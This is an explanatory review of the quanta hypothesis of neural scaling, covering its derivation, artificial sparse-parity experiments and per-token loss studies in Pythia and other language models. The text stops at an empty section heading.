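# Searching for discrete skill quanta inside trained language models

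## What a skill quantum is and what the hypothesis predicts

The quanta hypothesis is the conjecture that a neural network such as a language model acquires a very large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge as it grows or trains for longer, starting with those it needs most often. Under this hypothesis, the model either has or lacks each one. Each such unit is called a quantum (plural quanta), a name that alludes to Max Planck's packets of energy. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the hypothesis in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* to explain why the average error of language models falls smoothly and predictably as they get bigger, while particular abilities sometimes seem to appear all at once. If the hypothesis is right, the smooth decline in average error is the sum of many small jumps.

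### Training, loss and the Pythia models

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are the pieces that text is split into before the model processes it, mostly words and fragments of words. During training, the model predicts each next token in real text, and its loss on that token measures how bad the prediction was. The usual measure is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, a probability of 1 in 1,024 gives 10 bits, and a probability of 1 gives zero. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Per-token loss is the loss on a single token in a specific document, but scaling studies usually plot the average over millions of tokens.

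A model's parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. A training step computes the gradient on a batch of text and adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss. To study training, researchers save copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints. A run starts from random weights and takes the text in a random order, and a number called the seed fixes these random choices. Comparing two runs that differ only in their seed helps researchers distinguish a regular feature of training from an accident of one run.

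Most of the evidence about quanta comes from Pythia, a family of open models built for this sort of study. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of English text. Every model saw the same text in the same order. Each has 154 public checkpoints: one from before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps until training ended at step 143,000. A step covers about 2 million tokens, so neighbouring late checkpoints are about 2 billion tokens apart, and a drop in loss between them may have taken one step or a thousand. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added nine new seeds at each of five sizes, with each seed changing both the starting weights and the make-up of the batches. They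 did not repeat the runs for models above 410 million parameters because they lacked the computing power.

### A smooth average and sudden abilities

Over a wide range, a model's average loss falls as a power law in its number of parameters, the amount of training data or the number of training steps. Multiplying any one of these by a fixed factor removes a fixed percentage of the reducible loss, which is the part above the floor set by the unpredictability of the text itself. The power is called the scaling exponent, and it is small for language models. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 for parameters across the Pythia model sizes, which means that doubling the parameters removes between 5 and 6 percent of the reducible loss.

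By contrast, performance on a single ability often barely changes over a range of model sizes and then jumps. Some of this suddenness may be an artifact. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge an objection from Schaeffer and colleagues that it comes from how researchers score the tests, because a test that gives credit only for wholly correct answers can make steady progress look like a jump. This is a good reason to look at loss, which registers partial progress. But the objection does not explain every case. Induction heads, components that continue a sequence by finding an earlier copy of it in the text, form within a narrow window of training, and the change is visible inside the model as well as in its scores.

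Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, had already shown how a smooth power law can come out of all-or-nothing learning. He started from a difficulty. For a model with a fixed, finite number of parameters, theory typically gives an error that falls as n^(−1/2) or n^(−1) after n examples, while the measured curves of large networks fall more slowly than either. Hutter's remedy was a toy world with infinitely many things to know. Each example carries one discrete feature, feature i turns up with probability θᵢ, and the learner does nothing except memorise. It is right about every feature it has met before and wrong about every other. After n examples its expected error is

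E(n) = Σᵢ θᵢ (1 − θᵢ)ⁿ

which is the chance that feature i comes up next, times the chance that it has not come up so far, added over all features. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−(a+1)). The error then falls as n^(−a/(a+1)). At any moment most of the error comes from features with a frequency near 1/n, because the learner has already stored the commoner ones and the rarer ones hardly ever occur.

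Frequencies of this kind follow Zipf's law. In ordinary text, the k-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k, though *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) treats the law as a stylized fact rather than an exact formula. Hutter also found that, in his model, even features whose frequencies fall off exponentially produce a power-law learning curve, with an exponent of 1. A power law in that model is therefore weak evidence about the data, and the size of the exponent is more informative.

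In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, a 2022 write-up of experiments on very small models, Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum describe "phase changes", in which the loss on some task plateaus or falls slowly, then falls fast, then levels off. Nanda explains them in terms of circuits, groups of components that carry out a computation together. While every part of a circuit is still rough, improving any one of them barely lowers the loss, so the gradients are weak. As the parts improve, each makes the others more useful and progress speeds up. A large model contains many circuits, which form at different times, so its overall training loss curve would be the sum of many tiny phase changes and would look smooth. Nanda labelled this speculation. Unlike Hutter's memoriser, it offers a reason why gradient descent, which moves weights by small amounts, should produce jumps at all.

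### The three assumptions

Michaud and colleagues joined these lines of thought into a single conjecture with three parts:

1. Many prediction problems break down into a countable set of skills and pieces of knowledge, the quanta. A model has either learned a given quantum or not, and its performance depends only on which ones it has learned.
2. Some quanta reduce loss more than others, which gives them a natural order. A network under optimal training learns them in that order, and greater scale takes it further down the same list.
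3. The frequencies with which prediction draws on the quanta follow a power law.

The assumption of a fixed order is strong because it implies that a large model has all the skills of a small one, plus more, and does the old tasks in the same way. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that this could be false and that scaling might completely change what networks learn.

### From frequencies to scaling exponents

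Rank the quanta from most to least used, and let pₖ be the frequency of the k-th, meaning the share of tokens in the training text on which that quantum helps prediction. The power-law assumption is

pₖ = k^(−(a+1)) / ζ(a+1), with a > 0

where ζ(a+1) is the sum of k^(−(a+1)) over all k and serves only to make the shares add up to 1. Assume next that every token depends on one quantum, and that the loss on a token is b before the model learns its quantum and c afterwards, with the same b and c throughout. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of

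Lₙ = c + (b − c) × (pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …)

The second bracket is the share of tokens whose quantum is still missing. An integral from n to infinity approximates that sum well and comes to n^(−a) / (a ζ(a+1)), so that

Lₙ − c ≈ constant × n^(−a)

The reducible loss is thus a power law in the number of quanta learned. Its exponent is a, one less than the exponent of the frequencies, because summing the tail of a power law reduces the exponent by one. The result does not require b and c to be the same for every quantum. Under other assumptions, Michaud and colleagues still obtained power laws, some exact and others with a small logarithmic correction.

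An experimenter cannot set n directly, so each kind of scale needs a separate assumption. For parameters, the assumption is that every quantum takes up the same number of them, C. A network with N parameters then has room for about N/C quanta, and its reducible loss falls as N^(−a).

To see how loss scales with data, suppose a model must see at least τ examples of a quantum to learn it. A training set of D examples contains about D·pₖ that involve quantum k, so the model learns every quantum for which D·pₖ is at least τ. The rarest of these has a rank proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(a+1)). Substituting this rank for n gives a loss that falls as D^(−a/(a+1)). Hutter's exponent is the same, though his learner needs only one example.

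The predicted exponent for training steps is also a/(a+1), if the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency. That assumption has little support. Michaud and colleagues reason that rarer quanta may take proportionally longer to learn if their gradients are proportionally smaller.

With a = 0.083, the most used quantum would help on about 8 percent of all tokens, and the thousandth on about one token in 22,000. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.083), or about 4,200, times as many quanta, and therefore parameters. The largest Pythia model has only about 600 times as many parameters as the smallest (leaving out the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back), which is not enough for one halving. For training steps, the exponent is 0.083/1.083, or about 0.077, so a halving takes about 8,500 times as many steps. A quantum ten times rarer than another takes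 about ten times as many steps to learn. By the end of its run at step 143,000, a Pythia model should therefore have reached quanta about 143 times rarer than those it was learning at step 1,000.

Some of the simplifications are known to be wrong. In the derivation, parameters and data each separately limit the number of quanta, but larger networks learn more from the same data, and a developer can use more of one to make up for less of the other. The derivation also treats the quanta as independent, though a model presumably cannot learn long multiplication before it can multiply single digits. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a hierarchy, with some quanta depending on others, might be more realistic.

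The assumption of one quantum per token is too simple for real text. To predict the next word in a conversation between two physicists, a model has to use both grammar and physics. Michaud and colleagues borrow two terms from genetics to describe the difference. A monogenic token depends on a single quantum, as cystic fibrosis depends on a single gene, so its loss should fall in a single drop. A polygenic token depends on several quanta, so its loss should fall in several steps, or smoothly if there are many small contributions at different scales. Tokens lie on a spectrum, since one prediction may need two quanta and another fifty.

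### What the hypothesis predicts

Testing the hypothesis requires more detailed measurements than the average loss, because quite different theories predict the same smooth curve. The simplest, which Hutter reviews, approximates a smooth function of d variables by dividing its domain into a grid of m cells. The error then falls as m^(−1/d). This is a power law in model size, but it involves no skills or jumps.

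The most direct prediction is that, if quanta exist and some tokens are monogenic, the loss on those tokens should drop abruptly as model size or the number of training steps increases. It would count against the hypothesis if such drops turned out to be noise, or if closely spaced checkpoints showed them to be gradual. Michaud and colleagues propose training several seeds at each size to see whether the mean loss across seeds still drops sharply. A sharp drop in the mean would be good evidence for the hypothesis, but a smooth decline would be harder to interpret, because abrupt drops that occur at different points in different runs also average out to a slope. One would then have to look at the runs individually.

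It is doubtful whether knowledge of facts comes in quanta. Michaud and colleagues count retrieving a fact among the things a quantum might do. But Nanda, replying to a reader of the 2022 write-up, guessed that memorisation is not discrete. He suggested that a model with more parameters fits all its data points a little better instead of storing some perfectly and missing the rest, though he had not properly tested this.

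Tokens that depend on the same quantum should also have something in common inside the model, because the same mechanism predicts them. A method that groups tokens by what happens in the network, without regard to meaning, should therefore produce groups that a person can recognise as one skill, such as continuing a numbered list. Incoherent groups would count against the hypothesis, and so would groups that only collect tokens with the same correct answer. If two reasonable methods split the same tokens into unrelated groups, that would count against it almost as much, because an indivisible unit should not depend on the method used to find it.

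If the groups are quanta, their sizes should follow the quanta's frequencies. The sizes should form a straight line with a slope of −(a+1) when sorted from largest to smallest and plotted on logarithmic axes. For the exponent that Michaud and colleagues measured, that slope is about −1.08. A clearly different slope, or a line that bends, would be evidence against the assumption of power-law frequencies. A matching slope would be only weak evidence for quanta, because word frequencies already follow a power law with a slope near −1, so a method that only sorted tokens by the word to be predicted would give a similar slope.

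The remaining prediction is that models learn common quanta before rare ones, with a learning time inversely proportional to frequency, and that models with different seeds and sizes learn them in the same order. Counterexamples would include a skill that models reliably learn long before a much more common one, or two seeds that learn the same skills in substantially different orders. But frequency alone determines the order only because the derivation assumes that every quantum reduces the loss by the same amount and needs the same number of examples. Real skills surely differ in difficulty, which could explain the first kind of counterexample. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's memoriser with artificial data built from layers of nested rules. On such data the learning curve is S-shaped, and the amount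 of data needed to reach its steep part grows exponentially with the number of layers. A common skill with a deep structure could therefore be learned later than a rare, shallow one. A fair test of frequency needs an independent measure of difficulty, or skills that differ only in how often they occur.

### The missing definition

All of these tests are limited by the lack of a formal definition of "quantum". Michaud and colleagues describe it as "an indivisible computational module" that retrieves a fact, implements an algorithm or corresponds to some basic skill. They don't say how to tell whether a module is indivisible, or whether two behaviours draw on one module or two. In one small task from the 2022 write-up, the model saw a string of numbers, exactly one of which was 10 or more, and had to repeat that number at the end. A person would call this one skill, but the model learned ten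 separate rules, one for each large number, each with its own phase change. If the experimenters had tracked only the average over the task, they could have mistaken the ten changes for one gradual improvement.

Polygenic tokens, whose loss depends on many quanta, make the hypothesis even harder to test. A sharp drop in loss counts as the arrival of one quantum and a gradual decline as the arrival of many, so no single token's loss curve can contradict the hypothesis. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues wrote that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything models learn is discrete. They acknowledged that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, since gradual improvement is typical. In a January 2026 essay, Michaud conceded that no clean experiment could falsify the hypothesis.

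Narrower claims can still be falsified. An experimenter can name a skill, fix in advance which tokens depend on it and what level of loss counts as having learned it, and then check whether the loss on those tokens drops when the hypothesis predicts it should, given the skill's frequency. The hard part in natural text is knowing which tokens depend on which skill, but experimenters know this for artificial data because they wrote the skills into the task.

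## Artificial tasks in which the separate skills are known

Researchers can find out what quanta would look like by building them into the data. Michaud and colleagues did this in 2023 with multitask sparse parity, an artificial task that contains hundreds of separate skills whose frequencies the experimenters choose.

### Multitask sparse parity

The parity of a set of bits is 0 if the number of ones is even and 1 if it is odd. In a sparse parity problem, a network receives a long string of random bits and must output the parity of a few of them. The relevant bits are always the same, but the network has to learn from examples which ones they are. Finding only some of them does not improve its accuracy. A network that has found two of three relevant bits still performs at chance, because the third reverses the answer half the time.

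The multitask version adds control bits at the front of the string. Exactly one of them is 1, and its position determines which subtask applies. Each subtask has its own set of relevant bits among the remaining task bits. Here is a small example with three subtasks and eight task bits:

control bits 0 1 0, task bits 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 0

The second control bit is on. If subtask 2 depends on task bits 2 and 7, both of which are 1, the answer is 0. If the first control bit were on instead, and subtask 1 depended on task bits 1 and 3, the same task bits would give the answer 1. The network receives only the eleven bits and the correct answer.

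The main experiment used 500 subtasks and 100 task bits, and each subtask depended on three of the bits. The subtask frequencies followed the power law from the hypothesis with a = 0.4, so the i-th subtask had a frequency proportional to i^(−1.4). The most common subtask made up about a third of all examples and the rarest about one in 17,000. Michaud and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons on batches of 20,000 examples, so the rarest subtask appeared about once per batch.

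A network that guesses on a subtask has a loss of 1 bit on it, and one that has learned the subtask has a loss near zero. During training, the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, mostly earlier for the common subtasks, while the average loss fell smoothly. Results were similar when the width of the network or the amount of training data changed, with a rough threshold for each subtask. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) also describes these separate transitions. A real network can thus produce a smooth power law through the hypothesized mechanism, at least when the data have the right structure.

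The exponents fit the predictions less well. Michaud and colleagues counted a subtask as learned once its loss fell below 0.1 bits, and found that learning time grew as p^(−0.81), not the predicted p^(−1). A subtask ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long to learn. The average loss fell as a power of training steps, with an exponent of about 0.45 compared with a predicted 0.29. Faster learning of rare subtasks explains only part of this gap, since p^(−0.81) would give an exponent of about 0.35. The finite list of subtasks may explain some of the rest, because the loss approaches zero and the curve steepens as the network runs out of subtasks to learn.

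The exponents for parameters and data also differed from the predictions. The parameter exponent was below a when a was small and above it when a was large. The data exponent was too high for small a, probably because the experimenters measured each network at its lowest average test loss, before it had learned every subtask it could. When they also counted subtasks learned after that point, the number grew with the size of the training set roughly as predicted. Their gradient-based method of finding quanta recovered the known frequencies on this task only roughly.

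### Why rare skills arrive early

The predicted learning time of 1/p assumes that the weights move in proportion to the gradient, as they do in plain gradient descent (SGD). But these networks were trained with Adam, which rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so even a small gradient can produce a sizeable step.

In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network with Adam on two independent parity tasks, one of which appeared a tenth as often as the other. The rarer task took about twice as long to learn, not ten times as long, and it began to improve quickly only when the network had finished learning the more common one. They call this the Domino effect.

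To explain it, they simulated a simplified model in which each skill is a direction in weight space and the skill level is the distance moved along it. Under SGD, the gradients of two skills add up, and the rarer skill's learning time grew roughly as 1/p. They then tried SignGD, which moves every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of its gradient. At first, the more common skill has a much larger gradient and determines nearly all the signs. Once the network has learned that skill, its gradient vanishes and the network learns the rarer skill at full speed. Learning the rarer skill therefore takes about twice as long as learning the common one, however rare it is. Adam's results fell between those of SGD and SignGD.

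In the extreme case, the model learns skills one after another, each in the same number of steps, and the step exponent is a instead of a/(a+1). For a = 0.4, this raises the predicted exponent from 0.29 to 0.40, though the measured value, 0.45, is higher than both. Liu and colleagues reran multitask sparse parity with four settings of Adam, and the exponents for the best-performing settings tended to fall between the two predictions. Since Adam is also the standard optimizer for transformers, the 1/p rule probably overstates how late language models learn rare skills.

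### Skills that depend on one another

Independent subtasks leave out the possibility that one skill makes another easier to learn. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, introduced compositional sparse parity, in which several control bits can be on at once and the answer is the parity of all the bits relevant to the chosen subtasks. They used four simple subtasks with four relevant bits each, and a composite of all four, which is a 16-bit parity.

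When the five kinds of example were equally common, networks with two hidden layers learned the simple subtasks first, and 27 of 40 runs learned the composite within 2 billion examples. When the training data contained only the composite, none of the 40 runs learned it. If only frequency mattered, the second group would have done better, because the composite was five times as common in its training data. The networks trained on the mixture probably succeeded because they computed the four short parities in the first hidden layer and combined them in the second, so they never had to find a 16-bit parity from scratch. Networks with one hidden layer learned the composite in 19 of 40 runs, and much more slowly.

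Liu and colleagues tested the same idea with a control. Their network had to compute the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four bits. It began learning the third task just as it finished learning the first two. This timing could have been a coincidence, since four-bit parities are harder anyway, so they also tried replacing the third task with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which is equally complex but unrelated to the first two tasks. The network learned this replacement much later, so the first two skills had helped it learn the original third task.

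A network trained on separate skills does not necessarily learn them in separate parts. In another 2025 experiment, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of subtasks, then removed as many neurons as they could while keeping one family's composite task recoverable. A little retraining often restored some performance on the other family's composite task too. How entangled the two were depended heavily on the random seed. So if a quantum is a "module", it can't in general be a set of neurons that a researcher could cut out.

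### Demand and conditional complexity

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, put frequency and prerequisites into one formula. They call the frequency p of a quantum its demand. Suppose that building a missing quantum means moving the weights a distance d in some direction, and that the examples which need it have an average gradient of strength s in that direction. If other examples contribute nothing, each training step makes progress proportional to p × s, and so

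learning time ∝ d / (p × s) = κ / p, where κ = d / s

They call κ the conditional complexity because both d and s depend on what the network has already learned. For example, computing x⁸ directly is hard, but a network that can already square a number only has to do so three times. The priority of a quantum is p/κ, and the network should next learn the available quantum with the highest priority. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, so the results on Adam apply to it too. κ also needs an independent measure, as does any appeal to difficulty.

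Their first experiment avoids this problem by making the tasks equally complex. A network learned 64 two-bit parities whose frequencies were proportional to 1/rank. The rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80, so the network mostly learned the more common tasks first. Two more seeds gave −0.77 and −0.71, and randomly reassigning the frequencies among the tasks twice gave −0.71 and −0.63. These figures are a useful point of comparison for natural text because frequency leaves part of the learning order unexplained even when the skills are known and have the same logical form.

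Their hierarchical sparse parity arranges such parities in trees. The task at the root of a tree is an ordinary parity. Every other task combines its parent's answer with a parity of its own using NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. The NAND prevents a chain of tasks from reducing to one long parity. The network receives the bits, an arbitrary label for the task and the answer, but not the tree.

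A related experiment shows what a polygenic token might look like. Each of 32 tasks was the NAND of two parities, one used only by that task and one shared with other tasks. If only one parity is known, the answer is certain when that parity is 0 and equally likely to be 0 or 1 when it is 1, so the best possible average loss is half a bit. On the task that Minniti and colleagues followed, the network learned the private parity by step 750. The loss then stayed near half a bit for more than 10,000 steps, until the network learned the shared parity and the loss fell sharply. This was a single run, but the height of the plateau was predicted exactly in advance, which nobody can yet do for a token of English.

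The order of learning also depended on the mix of data. In trees with two levels, Minniti and colleagues changed only how often the child tasks appeared relative to their parents. At a ratio of 1.1, the network never learned a child before its parent in 96 comparisons pooled over three seeds. At a ratio of 2 it did so 7 times, and at a ratio of 5, 73 times. A network that learns the child first has presumably found a way to compute the answer without using the parent. This makes the idea of one fixed list of quanta harder to defend, since the same functions seem to break down into different units when their frequencies change.

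On larger trees, the fitted scaling exponents for parameters came within 6 percent of the predictions. The exponents for data were 10 to 27 percent too high and changed along the curve. In one case the predicted exponent was 0.25, but the fit gave 0.43 over the first half of the range and 0.12 over the second half.

### A transformer that names numbers

Minniti and colleagues then tried to recover quanta from a network without specifying them in advance. They trained a small three-layer transformer to write out 300 numbers of up to six digits in English, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six". For each predicted word and each interval of training, they estimated how much the weight updates in each layer reduced the loss on that word. They then approximated the resulting table with a few components, each consisting of a set of words it applies to and a curve showing when it was learned.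 They stopped adding components when the next would have explained less than 3 percent of the layer's variation, which left 13 candidate quanta.

From these they built a replacement model with about a third of the transformer's parameters. Given the correct preceding words, it chose the same next word as the transformer 84.7 percent of the time. When it wrote whole names by itself, it got 45.7 percent right, compared with 70.3 percent for the transformer. The two models agree on 346, where some of the 13 units have a recognisable role. One responds mainly to words for single digits, and another is active when the model writes a value in a group that has a hundreds digit. Others have odder descriptions, such as "unit lexeme or 5-digit input". Only 6 of the 13 matched their best description well (an F1 score of at least 0.7) on new examples.

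The method also builds in some of the discreteness it is meant to detect, because a component either applies to a word or does not. With that restriction, the components explained 45 to 53 percent of the variation in each layer, compared with 75 to 79 percent for the same number of unrestricted components. The number 13 also depends on the cut-off, since a cut-off of 1 percent gave 22 components. The learning curves looked step-like even though they were not forced into steps. Later components also tended to have lower demand relative to a rough measure of complexity, as the theory predicts. All of these results come from one training run, so it is unknown whether another seed would yield the same units.

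No unit reliably handled zeros inside a number, as in 3002, and the transformer made its largest errors on such numbers. A person writing a program for the task would include a rule for these zeros. When Minniti and colleagues used a model based on a hand-written program to guide the training of another transformer, that transformer's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 94.7 percent. Ordinary training had apparently not produced the program's way of dividing up the task.

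### Hidden progress beneath a flat loss

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) showed that networks trained on parity tasks make steady progress during the plateau, before the loss falls. If training were a random search, some runs would finish almost at once by luck, but none did in a million trials. The average gradient at the start of training already contains a faint signal about which bits matter. Training accumulates this signal, and the loss falls only once the weights on the relevant bits have outgrown the others. The largest change in any weight since the start is easy to track, and it grows steadily while the loss is flat.

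They also analysed an idealised network that multiplies together k weighted sums, each over a separate block of the input that contains one relevant bit. If every weight starts at 1, the weights on irrelevant bits don't change on average, while each relevant weight w grows at the rate w^(k−1). With three blocks this gives w = 1/(1 − t), where t is the fraction of the training time that has passed. If each block has 100 bits, the 99 irrelevant ones add noise with a typical size of about 10, which hides the relevant bit until w is about that large. Halfway through training w has doubled, but the network is still wrong 49.8 percent of the time. At 90 percent of the training time the error is about a third, and at 97 percent it is well below 1 percent. The weights change smoothly throughout, and the sudden drop in error comes from the way the error depends on them.

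When Barak and colleagues used large batches to train very wide networks whose neurons raise their input to a power, the error on the same parity problem fell steadily from the start, with no plateau. Whether a skill arrives abruptly therefore depends partly on the network. It can also depend on the optimizer. In the simplified model of Liu and colleagues, skill levels can take any value, yet under SignGD a rare skill still starts improving only after more common ones, and then improves quickly.

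"Discrete" can therefore mean only that the network's behaviour has two stable levels and passes between them quickly, even though there are intermediate states inside the network between having a skill and lacking it. In the run with 64 parities, the drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the median drop on a single task. This weaker meaning is enough for the derivation of the scaling laws, which only needs each skill's contribution to the loss to be nearly all or nothing at any given moment.

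Parity is an unusually favourable case even for this weaker claim, because knowing some of the relevant bits is no better than knowing none. Most language skills improve prediction even when only partly learned. A model that has partly learned which nouns follow an adjective predicts better than one that has not learned this at all, so its loss can fall while the skill is still forming. The hypothesis predicts the sharp drops seen in these tasks for monogenic tokens, but the drops give little reason to expect that such tokens are common in real text.

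## Loss on single tokens across model sizes

Unlike the parity tasks, ordinary text has no skill labels, but researchers can still compare how well models of different sizes predict a single token. Michaud and colleagues did this in 2023 with seven Pythia models, ranging from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (again not counting the token tables). They recorded each model's loss on each of about 10 million tokens from the test portion of the Pile.

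### The exponent of the average

The average loss of the six smaller models fell as a power of the number of parameters. The exponent was 0.083, close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020 on other models.

Michaud and colleagues left the largest model out of the fit because it did not lie on the curve. They did not identify a cause, but one possibility is a shortage of data. All Pythia models trained on the same text, which may have been too little to use the largest model's full capacity. If so, leaving it out would be reasonable. Even then, the exponent was fitted to only six points, and the power law fails at the largest size.

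For training steps, the measured exponents were between 0.037 and 0.06, lower than the predicted 0.077. In the parity networks, the loss had instead fallen faster than predicted. Michaud and colleagues also collected exponents for parameters and data from earlier studies of other networks, but these were too inconsistent to support or contradict the predicted relation between the two.

### The distribution of token losses

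A chart of the losses on individual parity examples would have two peaks, one at 1 bit for subtasks the network has not learned and one near zero for those it has. As the network learned more, examples would move from the peak at 1 bit to the one near zero. For the Pythia models, token losses near zero are by far the most common, and larger models reach them on more tokens, but the distribution has no second peak.

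Easy tokens barely affect the average loss. Michaud and colleagues weighted each loss by how often it occurs and found that tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, depending on model size, contribute most to the average. A loss in that range means the model gave the correct token a probability between 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,024. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.05 bits on 60 percent of tokens, 2 bits on 25 percent and 7 bits on 15 percent. Its average loss is 1.58 bits, and two thirds of that comes from the hardest 15 percent. Any explanation of why the average falls therefore has to cover what happens on hard tokens.

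The missing second peak rules out the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which every token has the same loss b before the model learns its quantum and the same loss c afterwards. The hypothesis could still hold if these losses differ from token to token. In an appendix, Michaud and colleagues consider a model that predicts a token from its overall frequency pₖ until it learns the relevant quantum, and perfectly afterwards. The loss before learning is −log₂ pₖ, which is 5 bits for a frequency of 1 in 32 and 10 bits for 1 in 1,024. Losses on unlearned tokens would then vary widely, but the average loss would still fall roughly as a power law. In another variant, learning a quantum multiplies the probability of the correct token by a fixed factor C, so the loss on that token falls by log C and can stay well above zero.

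The hypothesis has enough freedom to fit the observed distribution, but the view that models improve gradually on everything can fit it too. Distinguishing them requires comparing the loss on the same token across model sizes.

### One drop or many small ones

Michaud and colleagues inspected many loss curves, each showing the loss on one token against model size. On some tokens the loss dropped at a single size, but more often it dropped at several.

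Loss on a single token can fall abruptly or gradually as models get larger, as two invented examples show. In the first, a document contains a numbered list, and the model must predict the next number. From the smallest model to the largest, the losses are 6.1, 6.0, 6.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 bits. The three smallest models give the right number a probability of about 1 in 64, and the fourth gives it about 81 percent. In the second example, the token is a noun late in a conversation between two physicists, and the losses are 9.0, 8.2, 7.3, 6.5, 5.8, 5.0 and 4.3 bits. Each model does a little better than the one before, but the largest still gives the right word a probability of only about 1 in 20.

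Under the hypothesis, the number in the list is monogenic and the noun is polygenic. But the models' knowledge might instead improve gradually, in which case there are no quanta.

The polygenic reading can fit any falling curve, because seven models give only six differences in loss between neighbouring sizes, and a defender can posit a separate quantum to explain each one. A good fit is therefore not evidence for this reading.

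The polygenic reading preserves the scaling law if the contributions of several quanta to a token's loss add up, because the average loss over all tokens is then still a sum over quanta weighted by frequency. But contributions need not add up. In the task whose answer is the NAND of two parities, a network that has learned only how often each answer occurs has a loss of 0.81 bits. Learning either parity first lowers the loss by 0.31 bits, and learning the other then lowers it by the remaining 0.5, so how much a parity reduces the loss depends on whether it is learned first or second.

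The polygenic reading is testable if there is an independent way to identify the quanta. If the physicists' noun shares a quantum with a thousand other tokens, the loss on all of them should fall at the same model size. Methods that split a token's loss into several breakthroughs are used to look for these shared drops.

The abrupt curve is also weaker evidence of a sudden gain in skill than it looks. The seven models span a 340-fold range of sizes, so each is on average about 2.6 times the size of the one before. A skill that improved steadily over that interval would still appear as a single drop in loss. With only one training run at each size, the drop could also be noise.

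### Token curves in other model families

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, had already followed single tokens through the training of OPT, a family of models from Meta. They used six model sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and about 102,000 tokens from books. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. For each token, they fitted a straight line to its perplexity over the rest of training. They used these fits to sort the tokens into those still improving, those getting worse and those that had stopped changing. About 40 percent fell into none of these categories.

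Tokens whose perplexity had stopped changing in the 1.3-billion-parameter model after a tenth of its training had also stopped improving in larger models. But tokens that had stopped improving in the largest model were still improving in smaller ones. Most of these tokens were function words and punctuation. When Xia and colleagues plotted the perplexity of a group of tokens against each model's overall perplexity, the curves for different sizes nearly coincided. This supports the assumption that models of all sizes learn the same things in the same order.

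Xia and colleagues found no phase changes in anything they examined, but fitting straight lines and averaging over groups would smooth over jumps that happened at different times. Their results are therefore weak evidence on whether models learn to predict single tokens in jumps.

Stranger still, the loss on some tokens rose during the training of the 1.3-billion-parameter model, while in larger models the loss on the same tokens rose and then fell. If learning a quantum lowered the loss on the tokens that use it and didn't affect the others, no token's loss should rise steadily. Learning a skill could plausibly lower the loss on average while raising it on particular tokens, but allowing for this gives the hypothesis yet another way to fit any curve.

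The most direct recent study is by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They trained 60 models with roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each, tuning the design and training settings for each size. They measured size by the amount of computation per token, which varied twelvefold, because their models use only some of their parameters on any one token. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token:

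loss(x) ≈ c + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(x − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here x is model size, τ is the size at the midpoint of the drop, Δ is the height of the drop, λ is its steepness and c is the loss after it. The values of τ roughly followed a power law, with most tokens improving at small sizes and fewer and fewer at larger ones. Wang and colleagues then replaced each token's drop with one average shape, shifted to that token's τ. The sum of these shifted curves reproduced the rate at which the average loss fell. They found the same pattern when they varied the amount of training data at a fixed model size.

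This is good evidence that tokens differ mainly in when their loss drops. If the share of tokens with a τ above x falls as a power of x and each drop is narrow, the average loss falls with the same power, much as it does when we add up the quanta a model still lacks.

The evidence that the drops are abrupt is weaker. An S-shaped curve with a small λ is a gentle slope, and Wang and colleagues say they use the curve to locate the main drop, not to claim that losses follow it exactly. The reconstruction would also work just as well with wide drops, provided that the drops had the same average shape for tokens learned at small and large sizes. A better test would leave out some sizes, fit both an S-shaped curve and a gradual alternative such as a power law to each token's remaining losses, and compare how well they predict the omitted ones.

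Wang and colleagues also suggest that a token becomes easy only when the model has learned all the regularities it depends on. The loss on a token that needs five quanta would then still drop only once, because learning the first four would not visibly reduce it. If so, a token with an abrupt curve isn't necessarily monogenic, just as one with a smooth curve isn't necessarily polygenic.

### Whether sudden abilities come from the scoring

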